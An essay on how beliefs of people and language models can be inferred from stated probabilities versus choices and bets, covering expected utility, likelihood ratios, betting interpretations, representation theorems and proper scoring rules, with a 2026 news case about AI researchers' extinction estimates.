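# Stated and Revealed Belief as Evidence of What People and Language Models Believe

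## Inferring a belief from words and from conduct

People and, more recently, language models give two kinds of evidence about what they believe. They say how likely they think something is, and they make choices that are good or bad depending on how likely it is. Economists long preferred to study choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes their standard practice as inferring people's beliefs and preferences from what they did. Since the early 1990s, survey researchers in economics have increasingly asked people for their probabilities directly. The two methods often give different answers about the same person.

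In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, but he did not resign.

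Many readers could not reconcile the stated belief that AI might kill everyone with working at a company that builds it. *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, by Goedecke, reports a common reaction that nobody could really believe this, because anyone who did would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, took Hubinger at his word and guessed that the builders see themselves as prophets of a new age. Nolan also reports an explanation from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. So some observers concluded from this conduct that AI researchers do not believe what they say, while others concluded that they do believe it but have strange goals or expect their competitors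 to be worse.

### Credence, utility and an umbrella

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, written by convention as a probability from 0 to 1. A *stated belief* is what a person or model says it believes, in words or as a number. Hubinger's stated belief is a credence above 0.1. A *revealed belief* is the credence an observer infers from choices, given assumptions about what the chooser wants.

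Those assumptions matter a lot, because beliefs without wishes do not produce choices. Decision theorists represent wishes by *utility*, a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), where the sum runs over every outcome o that action A might have. According to decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility.

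Suppose that somebody is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Carrying it costs 1 unit of utility, rain or shine. Getting soaked costs 10, and a dry walk with free hands costs nothing. If p is the walker's credence in rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it has −10p. Carrying wins when p is greater than 0.1. An observer who knows both costs, and who assumes that the walker maximises expected utility, can therefore conclude from the umbrella that p exceeds 0.1, and nothing more. A credence of 0.11 and a credence of 0.99 lead to the same act. (Leaving the umbrella at home would have been more informative, since it would confine p to the narrow range below 0.1.)

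An observer learns less without knowing how much the walker minds carrying an umbrella or getting soaked. The threshold is the disutility of carrying the umbrella divided by the disutility of a soaking. It might be 0.01 for a walker in a silk suit and 0.5 for one who hates carrying things and dries quickly. If the observer cannot tell which walker this is, they can conclude from the umbrella only that the walker's credence in rain is above 0.01, which is true of almost anyone in a rainy country.

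Knowing how the walker ranks the outcomes is also not enough to infer the walker's belief about rain from the choice. In a version of the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the credence in rain stays at 0.6. If the walker's utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice changes because the break-even credence rises from one half to two thirds, and 0.6 lies between them.

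Many pairs of credence and utility explain one choice equally well, so the choice alone does not fix the credence. This is called the *identification problem*. Manski illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists had taken this as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two preferences (keep as much as possible, or care equally about both payoffs) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are entirely selfish but expect low offers to be refused. Even an economist who knew that a proposer was fair-minded could not tell from an even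 split which expectations the proposer held, because two of the three sets lead a fair-minded proposer to offer half.

To infer people's wishes from their choices, economists have usually assumed that people's expectations are objectively correct. This doesn't help anyone who wants to learn the beliefs, and Manski finds the assumption often "implausible in the extreme". He proposes collecting stated probabilities alongside the choices. An observer can also try to infer beliefs from bets, by setting the stakes and looking for an agent's betting rate (the price, as a share of the prize, at which it would take either side). However, the prize may itself be worth more or less to the agent depending on whether the claim is true, a complication called state-dependent utility.

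An act is evidence about a credence only if the truth of the claim changes how much the act is worth. This condition is often missing from the argument about Hubinger. If the walker's umbrella is full of holes, leaving it at home is no evidence about whether he expects rain. Quitting a job at Anthropic does not protect anyone from extinction, so a researcher deciding whether to stay should consider how much staying raises or lowers the risk. If he thinks his safety research helps, he has more reason to stay the higher he puts the danger. But a researcher who puts it at one in a thousand may also stay, for the salary, so staying is only weak evidence of how likely a researcher thinks extinction is.

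### How strong is a piece of evidence?

A single act or sentence seldom establishes what a credence is, so an observer has to judge how much to update on it. The standard method is to divide the probability of the act or sentence if the credence is high by its probability if the credence is low. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. According to the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* sets out, evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival exactly when it is more probable on the first than on the second, and the ratio measures how strong the support is. The observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the updated odds.

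Words can be stronger evidence of belief than conduct, as an example with invented numbers shows. A woman has an umbrella in her bag on 90% of the days when her credence in rain is high and on 60% of the days when it is low, so seeing the umbrella gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of high credence. If a colleague with no stake in the matter asks her about the weather, she answers that it will probably rain on 80% of her high-credence days and on 4% of the others, so hearing that answer gives a ratio of 20. An observer who starts at even odds should put the chance that her credence is high at 60% after seeing only the umbrella and at 95% after hearing only the answer.

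Nearly all founders raising money tell investors that their product will succeed. Suppose 95% of confident founders say this and 80% of doubtful ones do. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so the claim raises the chance that a founder is confident from 50% to 54%. Now suppose the founder puts her life savings into the company, which perhaps 20% of confident founders and 2% of doubtful ones would do. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the investment alone would raise the chance from 50% to 91%. The investment is strong evidence even though most confident founders wouldn't make it, because doubtful founders are much less likely to make it.

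An observer can conclude little when the founder does *not* invest her savings. Among confident founders, 80% don't, compared with 98% of doubtful ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.8, and a 50% probability that she is confident falls only to 45%. An act that requires great sacrifice can be strong evidence of a belief, even though its absence is almost no evidence against it. This is why the argument that people don't really fear extinction because nobody bombs data centres fails. Hardly anyone commits political violence, whatever they believe. If even one in a thousand people who feared extinction bombed a data centre, and nobody else did, the fact that a person hadn't would have a likelihood ratio of 0.999.

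Coxon's resignation strengthens his words as evidence of his belief, though it doesn't measure his credence. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left two months before his equity vested and so had nothing more to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. That removes one reason someone with a low credence might have used the same alarming words, and words that fewer doubters would say have a higher likelihood ratio. Other reasons remain, since Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and people also leave jobs because they dislike how the place is run. He and Hubinger also made opposite choices despite largely agreeing in what they say about the danger.

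A likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the two probabilities used to calculate it, and disputes are usually about those probabilities. A ratio of 10 in one application also may not represent the same strength of evidence as a ratio of 10 in another. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who gave the law of likelihood its modern form, later saw this problem, and *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to solve it.

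### What distorts reports and choices

People are often suspected of stating beliefs for effect. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many took it for fear marketing, while others took it for a blunder. If it was marketing, the stated number is too high. But Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), alleges that executives tone down their language for the press to sound sensible and admit to more fear in private. An observer who knows only that a speaker has an audience therefore can't tell whether to adjust the stated belief up or down.

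Carelessness is harder to spot, because a careless respondent may not be hiding anything. A survey answer has no consequences for the respondent, who may never have thought about the question before. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. If losing control is one of several routes to the same disaster, the second figure should be smaller.

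Some reports of belief leave unclear what the person believes. In 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The number is precise, but an observer can't tell whether it covers only extinction or also a dictatorship or a very bad war.

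People can also be sincerely wrong about themselves. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues in good faith that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised by a clever remark from a black student than from a white one, and her bias affects her grading. Paying her to answer honestly would not change what she says, because she is already being honest.

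Choices can also mislead an observer about what someone believes. Schwitzgebel's Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed and understands this, but the next morning he drives towards it anyway, out of habit. An observer who saw only the car would infer that he thinks the bridge is open. Schwitzgebel also discusses a skater who knows that the ice is thin but does not warn the others. The sun may have blinded him so that he cannot see them, which is a constraint on what he can do, or he may enjoy watching them fall through, which is a goal few observers would guess. Strategy can mislead too, as when the selfish proposer offers half because of how the other player may respond.

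Philosophers disagree about what Juliet or Ben believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler side with the considered judgment and count the rest as something other than belief. David Hunter sides with the conduct. Schwitzgebel rejects both answers and thinks a careful observer should describe how the person tends to speak, feel and act instead of saying yes or no. He adds that a single degree of belief is often too simple for such cases. That seems right about Juliet, whose attitude has many parts, but it seems less of a problem for a narrow question such as whether it will rain by noon. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, suggests that the degree of belief itself changes with the situation. A man who says over dinner that death is not bad, but trembles when it comes near, may be revealing his belief accurately both times. If Rowbottom is right, a mismatch between words and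 conduct need not mean that either is faulty evidence.

Reports allow one check that doesn't require a theory of what the speaker wants. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. Of all the things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, 70% happen. Calibration is measured over a large set of forecasts, so it can't be used to test Hubinger's single one. A model can also be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence never helps anyone pick out the wrong answers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time.

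Calibration measures the accuracy of stated probabilities, not whether the speaker believes them. A weather forecaster who announced her town's average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated, even if she was privately certain of a storm on some of those days. An honest person can also be badly calibrated. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models, which may state probabilities that do not reflect whatever governs their decisions.

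### The same questions about language models

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The text that a user supplies is the *prompt*. Asking a person for a probability can change the choice she makes a minute later. Experimenters can avoid this with a model, because a fresh conversation contains nothing from the last one unless somebody puts it there. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities and for decisions on the same medical cases in separate conversations, so that neither answer could affect the other.

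Models also offer two measures of confidence where a person offers one. A *verbalised probability* is one that the model writes out when asked, such as "70%". A *token probability* is the chance that the model assigns to a particular next piece of text, such as "yes". The token probability depends heavily on the text that comes before, which is a reason not to treat it as the model's real credence and dismiss the verbalised one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five fairly small open models to questions from four datasets, and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The same answers averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether the verbalised or the token probability looked better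 calibrated.

Calibration also depends on how a model was trained. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text, then train it on example answers and people's ratings of its replies to make it a useful assistant. According to the research that *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews, token probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage and become less so with further training. After both stages, a model's verbalised probability is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities.

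The identification problem is more severe for models in one respect. Experimenters can usually assume that a person would like more money, but Yamin and colleagues argue that any such assumption about a model's utility is hard to justify. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) raises the case of a model that calls an event 60% likely and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1. The bet breaks even at a credence of one third, so an agent that wanted the winnings and had a credence of 0.6 would take it. Perhaps imaginary winnings don't affect the model's choices, or training has made it refuse gambles in general. The 60% may also have been a noisy reading of some lower number. Or there may be no single quantity behind the two answers, so "belief" is a provisional word for whatever credence would account for both a model's reports and its choices, if any credence does.

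## Why a bet does not define a belief

An observer who sees somebody pick up an umbrella has to guess what staying dry is worth to them. A bet for money seems to remove the guesswork, because the observer chooses the stakes. The old method of measuring belief is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds a person will accept. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey judged this method "fundamentally sound". *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) quotes the passage. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined probability in a similar way in his 1935 Paris lectures, published in 1937.

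Many philosophers have held that a credence simply is a betting rate, a view called the *betting interpretation*. Suppose a woman's credence in rain at noon tomorrow is 0.7. For her, a bet that pays £1 if it rains then and nothing if it doesn't pays 70p on average, so she should give at most 70p for it. The betting interpretation reverses this reasoning. If she would buy the bet for anything up to 70p and sell it for 70p or more, then her credence is 0.7. On the more plausible version of the view, being disposed to bet this way is enough, even if she never does.

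The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares measuring belief with bets to weighing. A lump of iron has no numbers inside it, but a physicist can call one lump the standard kilogram and count how many copies of it balance another lump. In a bet, the £1 prize serves as the standard kilogram, and the price at which a person would take either side is the point of balance. This gives the number 0.7 a clear meaning. If the number measured the intensity of a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to explain why that feeling ought to follow the evidence or guide choices.

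The betting interpretation also suggests why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man's credence is 0.4 that one horse will win a race and 0.2 that another will, but only 0.5 that one or the other will. He would pay 40p for a bet that pays £1 if the first horse wins and 20p for the same bet on the second, and he would sell for 50p a bet that pays £1 if either wins. If someone makes all three trades with him, he loses 10p whichever horse wins the race. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and anyone whose betting rates break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one.

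All of this assumes that the bettor cares only about money, that twice as much money is worth twice as much to her, and that money is worth the same to her whether or not the claim is true. She must also have no feelings about betting itself, and being offered the bet must not change her belief.

### Poor bettors and reluctant ones

Money usually matters less to people the more of it they have. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that the utility of a sum of money is its logarithm, so that every doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. He was trying to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game. The game pays £2 if the first toss is tails, £4 if the first tails comes on the second toss, £8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Its average payoff is infinite, but on Bernoulli's proposal it is worth only £10.95 to someone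 who owns £1,000.

Suppose Bernoulli is right about a woman who has only £1 and a credence of exactly 0.5 in rain. She should pay at most about 38p for a £1 bet on rain, because losing a given amount would hurt her more than gaining it would help. For the same reason, she should not sell the bet for less than about 62p. She would not be willing both to buy and to sell the bet at any single price, so she has no betting rate. An observer who saw only what she was willing to pay would put her credence at 0.38.

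Smaller stakes mostly solve this problem. If the same woman owned £1,000, she would pay 49.99p for the £1 bet. But she would also have little reason to think hard about a bet that could hardly affect her. And each extra pound isn't always worth slightly less than the last. The textbook gives the example of a traveller who has £1.50 but needs £1.70 for the bus, and who otherwise faces a long walk in the rain. He would sensibly stake his £1.50 on a coin toss that pays £1.70 for heads, even though he would be paying 88% of the prize for a bet that he gives a 50% chance of winning.

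Another difficulty Ramsey saw is that people may have "a special eagerness or reluctance to bet". Somebody who thinks gambling is sinful may refuse every bet on rain and still be almost certain that it will rain. On the betting interpretation she would have no credence in rain, which is absurd. If betting rates are only a way of measuring credences, her refusal just means that the method doesn't work on her.

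### When the offer changes the belief

The objections so far concern what the bettor wants. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe an *interference problem* that would remain even for someone who valued money in proportion to its amount and had no qualms about gambling. A person who is fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight may lie awake if she has bet money on it. Someone who is nearly certain that he will buy no bets today should not pay even 10p for a bet that pays £1 if he buys none, since buying it would make him lose. Ramsey had noticed the problem earlier and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge that changes the field.

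Offering a bet can interfere with measuring a belief even when it doesn't affect the outcome of the event. If a stranger at the racecourse is keen to sell a bet on a particular horse, a sensible buyer will wonder what the stranger knows and become less confident that the horse will win. At best, the bet then measures her belief after hearing the offer, but the experimenter wanted to know what she believed before. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also describe a bookmaker who makes people agree to a bet before he reveals which side they are to take. His offer gives them no reason to raise or lower their credence, but it does give them reason to suspect that he knows more than they do and will pick the better side for himself. They should therefore turn down odds that match their credence.

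Bets on one's own actions are even worse evidence of belief. Suppose a man nearly always takes the bus to work and would need £5 to make walking worthwhile. If he is offered a bet that he will walk tomorrow, at a price of 90p for a £1 prize, he declines because winning would gain him only 10p. If the price is £90 and the prize £100, he accepts and walks because winning would gain him £10. The price is 90% of the prize both times, and an observer can't learn from either response how likely he thought he was to walk before he was offered a bet. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi concluded from cases like this that people have no credences about what they are currently deciding to do. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the argument would also rule out credences about any future action, which people plainly have.

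They then work out which belief a bet does reveal. Very roughly, a rational bettor will accept a bet on a claim A if the price, as a share of the prize, is no higher than

P(A would be true if she made the bet | she has the opportunity to make it).

This equals her plain credence P(A) when betting would not affect whether A is true and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about A. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), the longer version of their paper, states the same two conditions. An experimenter can nearly meet both by offering a bet on whether it will rain tomorrow, at a price that a computer draws at random. The bettor can't change the weather, and a random price gives her no evidence about it. So interference rules out defining credence as a betting rate, but many bets are still usable as evidence of credence.

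### When the truth of the claim changes what money is worth

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb devised a case in which a bettor's credence doesn't change, but her betting rate still fails to match it. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers her a bet on heads. She knows that if it lands heads, all the banknotes involved will turn out to be forgeries. If she wins, she gets worthless paper, and if she loses, she loses real money, so she should refuse to pay anything for the bet even though her credence in heads is one half.

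This is an extreme case of state-dependent utility, and a little algebra covers the milder ones. Let p be the agent's credence in a claim. Let an extra pound be worth a to her if the claim is true and b if it is false. She pays a price r for a bet with a £1 prize. If the claim is true, she gains 1 − r pounds, worth a(1 − r). If it is false, she loses r pounds, worth br. She is indifferent between buying and selling when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

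p·a·(1 − r) = (1 − p)·b·r

Solving for r gives her betting rate:

r = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the betting rate is p, as the betting interpretation requires. If p is 0.5 and money is worth half as much when the claim is true, the rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third. If money is worth nothing when the claim is true, the rate is 0 for every credence short of certainty. (At certainty the formula gives 0 divided by 0, because the bettor is sure the money will be worthless.) Wagers on the end of the world are therefore poor evidence of how likely people think it is.

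Money can also be worth more when the claim is true. Somebody owns £10,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost her £9,000. If Bernoulli's logarithm describes her, a pound is worth ten times as much to her after the disaster as without it. By the formula, she would pay up to 34p for a small bet that pays £1 if the disaster happens. Someone who took that price for her credence would think her almost seven times as worried as she is. (Insurance companies live off this difference. She would happily pay £1,000 for a policy that covers the whole £9,000, although on average it pays out £450.)

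The formula is easier to read in odds. Dividing r by 1 − r gives

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

so the betting odds are the agent's own odds multiplied by the relative value of money. A betting rate of one third fits a credence of one third if money is worth the same either way. It fits a credence of 0.9 if money is worth an eighteenth as much when the claim is true. Offering more bets of the same kind doesn't help, since each of them measures the same product. The observer needs some independent evidence of a / b, such as knowing what else would happen to the person if the claim were true. The formula is exact only for stakes too small to change the value of money by themselves.

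### From bets to preferences

Ramsey avoided the problem of money's diminishing value by not using money. In outline, the experimenter begins with what Ramsey called an ethically neutral claim, one that the subject doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose the subject prefers a weekend by the sea to a new book, and doesn't mind whether she gets the weekend on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. Then her credence in heads must be one half. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, offers a newer theorem that doesn't need ethically neutral claims.

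With the coin, the experimenter can measure her utilities. He sets the book at 0 and the weekend at 10. If she values a good dinner as much as a coin toss between the book and the weekend, the dinner is worth 5. If she values a concert ticket as much as a coin toss between the dinner and the weekend, the ticket is worth 7.5. He then offers her the weekend if it rains on Saturday and the book if it doesn't. If she values this deal as much as the concert ticket, he infers that her credence in rain is 0.75. But a weekend by the sea is worth less in the rain, so her credence may be higher. The experimenter no longer needs money, but he still has to assume that his prizes are worth the same whether or not the claim is true.

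In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result. He started from a person's ranking of acts, where an act determines what she gets in each possible state of the world. Suppose she would rather get a prize if it rains than hold 60 of the 100 tickets in a fair draw for the same prize, but would rather hold 70 tickets than get the prize if it rains. Her credence in rain is then between 0.6 and 0.7, and a draw with more tickets in total could narrow that range. Savage showed that if her ranking satisfies certain conditions, there is exactly one probability function and essentially one utility function that together give expected utilities matching her ranking. Results of this kind are called *representation theorems*.

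The conditions are demanding. Her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers a walk to a film and a film to a party, she prefers the walk to the party. They must also satisfy independence, which means that if two acts have the same outcome in some circumstance, changing that shared outcome should not change which act she prefers. The economist Maurice Allais found choices that break this rule. Many people would take a guaranteed million over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. The first choice implies that 11% of the utility of one million is more than 10% of the utility of five million, and the second implies that it is less. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*,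 cite experiments in which people reliably broke both independence and transitivity.

One can defend expected utility theory against apparent counterexamples by adding to people's utilities. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A defender could say that these shoppers take special pleasure in large percentage discounts. But if every impulse and bias counts as part of a person's utility, then her utility is whatever her beliefs don't explain about her choices, and no choice could show that she failed to pursue what she wanted.

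Even if somebody's preferences satisfy every condition, so that she can be described as an expected utility maximiser with certain credences, it doesn't follow that she is one. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of Moriarty but leaves his preferences alone. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he goes on choosing whatever keeps her safe. Savage's method would still assign him his old beliefs and goals. A defender may say that this case is psychologically impossible, but that would be a substantive claim about how minds work, which the theorem doesn't establish. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise objects that nothing in these theorems indicates that the constructed probabilities must be the agent's degrees of belief.

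The word "unique" also promises too much. Savage's result picks out one function among those that obey the rules of probability and combine with utility by expected utility. Drop those restrictions and there are endless others. Meacham and Weisberg's example is

f(p) = 1 / (1 − p) − 2

which turns a credence of 0.5 into 0, a credence of 0.75 into 2 and a credence of 0.9 into 8. These numbers break the rules of probability, but they put claims in the same order. An agent whose confidence really came in such numbers, and who converted them back by the appropriate formula whenever she had to choose, would make exactly the same choices as an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

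Lyle Zynda responded in 2000 that the two descriptions are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, and that only the order they share is real. On this view, a person can really think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely they think it is. Meacham and Weisberg think that this gives up too much. If only the order were real, they argue, it would make no sense to say that one person is more confident of rain than another. Nor could we explain why somebody chooses instantly between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and on George W. Bush being an alien, but hesitates between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. They seem to be right. The umbrella is another example, because whether to carry one depends on whether the credence in rain is above 0.1, and an order alone doesn't settle that.

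If a person's utilities are state-dependent, her choices do not determine a unique credence function, even if she maximises expected utility with real probabilities. The woman whose credence is 0.5, and for whom every prize is worth half as much if the claim is true, makes the same choices as someone with a credence of one third whose prizes are worth the same either way. The standard theorems permit only one credence function for these choices because they assume that a prize's worth does not depend on whether the claim is true. An observer who relies on them will therefore wrongly assign her a credence of one third.

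### Credence as a primitive

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek concluded in 2007 that it is a mistake to define degree of belief through choice. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences. He doesn't care whether he wins a bet or gets wet, so he has no betting rates or ranking of acts from which to construct a probability. Yet he can look at a dark sky and be fairly confident that it will rain. Eriksson and Hájek therefore treat degree of belief as *primitive*, meaning that decision theory should use the concept without defining it in terms of anything else.

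Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, takes the other side and says that critics often dismiss preference-based accounts of belief without serious consideration. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A follower of Ramsey can say that when the monk expects rain, he is in the sort of state that makes people carry umbrellas if they also want to stay dry. He doesn't want to stay dry, so the state has no effect on what he does. The monk is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every credence shows up in preferences, but not obviously to the claim that credences are the states that usually guide preferences. Interpretationists, who think that an agent believes whatever makes best sense of its words and conduct taken together, could say something similar, and some philosophers extend their view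 to language models.

Defenders of betting can also draw on the literature on dispositions to argue that a disposition can exist even if testing it would remove it. A live wire may be disposed to conduct electricity when touched, even though a circuit breaker would cut the current at the first touch. Similarly, a person may be disposed to bet at 0.7 even though an actual offer would change her mind. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive but are uneasy about it, because a circuit breaker is an exception, whereas the offer of a bet could interfere with a belief about almost anything. A disposition that can hardly ever be observed is a poor way to make beliefs observable.

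Another defence imagines a copy of the bettor in some other world, betting on what happens in this one, so that her bets can't affect events here. But she might still learn something from being offered a bet, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson have a deeper objection. Anyone who adjusts the imaginary bets until they match the original person's credences must already understand what those credences are, so the bets don't explain them. This objection seems decisive against defining belief by betting.

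The objection has much less force against betting as a measurement, which is how the philosopher Richard Jeffrey understood it. Thermometers work only within a certain range, and nobody concludes that temperature doesn't exist. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that a thermometer's range is known, whereas there is no list of claims on which betting is reliable, since the offer of a bet might reveal something about any claim. But the range could be defined by circumstances rather than by claims. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives a false reading at any temperature, so people move it into the shade. Experimenters can likewise use random prices, small stakes and claims that the bettor can neither influence nor profit from in other ways. Primitivists can accept this, because they can use bets to estimate credence without defining it in terms of bets.

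Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that beliefs have two functions, to track the truth and to guide behaviour. Betting reflects only part of the second. For example, confidence can calm a learner driver and so help her pass her test, an effect that does not depend on her weighing up options. Meacham and Weisberg also leave the definition open, and expect psychologists to refine the everyday notion of confidence by experiment. They grant that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of, but object that everyone knew this before there were any theorems. That is a fair objection to a theory of what belief is, but the rough tendency is still useful to an observer who only wants evidence of a belief.

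### When judgment and habit disagree

So far we have assumed that there is a single credence, which bets can match or fail to match. Meacham and Weisberg point out, following David Christensen, that many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off their desk. This may only be disgust, which an economist could count as part of a person's utility. Fear is harder to treat this way because it looks so much like an expectation that something bad will happen.

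Tamar Gendler's best-known example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors walk onto it knowing that it will hold them, but many of them tremble. In 2008 she introduced the word *alief* for the state that makes them tremble. An alief combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge (to get off), and the surroundings trigger it automatically. She distinguishes it from belief because a belief should change when the evidence does. A visitor who already believes the glass is safe may be just as frightened after hearing how much weight it can bear.

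If considered judgment settles what a person believes, as Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold, then the man on the glass believes that it is safe, which explains why he stepped onto it. An ordinary tourist who thought there was even a one in a thousand chance of falling to his death would have stayed off it. The view is harder to accept for Juliet, the racially biased professor in Schwitzgebel's example. Calling her bias a mere alief makes it sound like a momentary reflex, when it affects deliberate decisions about other people over many years.

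David Hunter's view that conduct settles what someone believes handles Juliet's case better. But the man on the walkway has staked his life on the glass while gripping the handrail, so we have to say which conduct reveals his belief. If we choose the voluntary act of stepping out because it fits what he says, we are again using his judgment to decide what he believes.

Perhaps he believes both that the glass is safe and that it isn't. This accounts for everything he does, but it is little help to an observer trying to work out his credence without a further account of which belief governs which act. Expected utility requires a single probability that the glass will break, and the average of a tiny probability and a large one would still be high enough to predict that he stayed in the car.

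Schwitzgebel's view that neither judgment nor conduct settles what someone believes comes from his *dispositional* account of belief. To believe something is to be disposed to say it, act on it, feel surprised when it turns out false, and so on. Most people who believe that their train leaves at nine have nearly all of these dispositions, so it is correct to say that they believe it. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in racial equality. The man on the walkway seems a much easier case than Juliet's. He has almost all the dispositions of someone who trusts the glass, including those that could kill him if he were wrong, so there is little harm in saying that he believes it will hold.

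On the dispositional account, a betting rate is one disposition among many. It usually matches a person's considered judgment, because people stop to think before they bet. Juliet would bet on racial equality at the same odds she defends in seminars. An experimenter who wanted to detect her bias through bets would have to ask her about particular students, perhaps by having her set odds on each one getting a top mark after a few seconds of conversation, and then compare her odds with the marks the students got from examiners who didn't know who they were.

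## Laboratory experiments that pay for accurate beliefs

Accepting or refusing a bet shows only whether a person's credence is above or below the probability implied by the bet's price. To get a number, experimenters can ask for the probability itself and pay people according to how accurate it turns out to be, but some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose a woman's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7, and an experimenter will pay her 1p for every percentage point she assigned to the outcome that occurs. Reporting 70% would earn her 70p if it rains and 30p if it doesn't, which is 58p on average. Reporting 100% would earn her £1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, which is 70p on average, so she can expect to earn more by exaggerating.

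A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which an agent maximises its expected payment by reporting its true credence. The most common one is the *quadratic scoring rule*. According to *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013), Brier derived it in 1950 to give weather forecasters a reason to offer honest opinions.

### Paying for an honest probability

Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports a probability q of rain receives 1 − (1 − q)² pounds if it rains and 1 − q² pounds if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected payment is

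E(q) = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²)

Multiplying this out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q², which is the same as

E(q) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so she should report p. If her credence is 0.7, her expected payment is 0.79 − (q − 0.7)² pounds, which is 79p if she reports 70%, 78p if she reports 80%, 75p if she reports 50% and 70p if she reports 100%.

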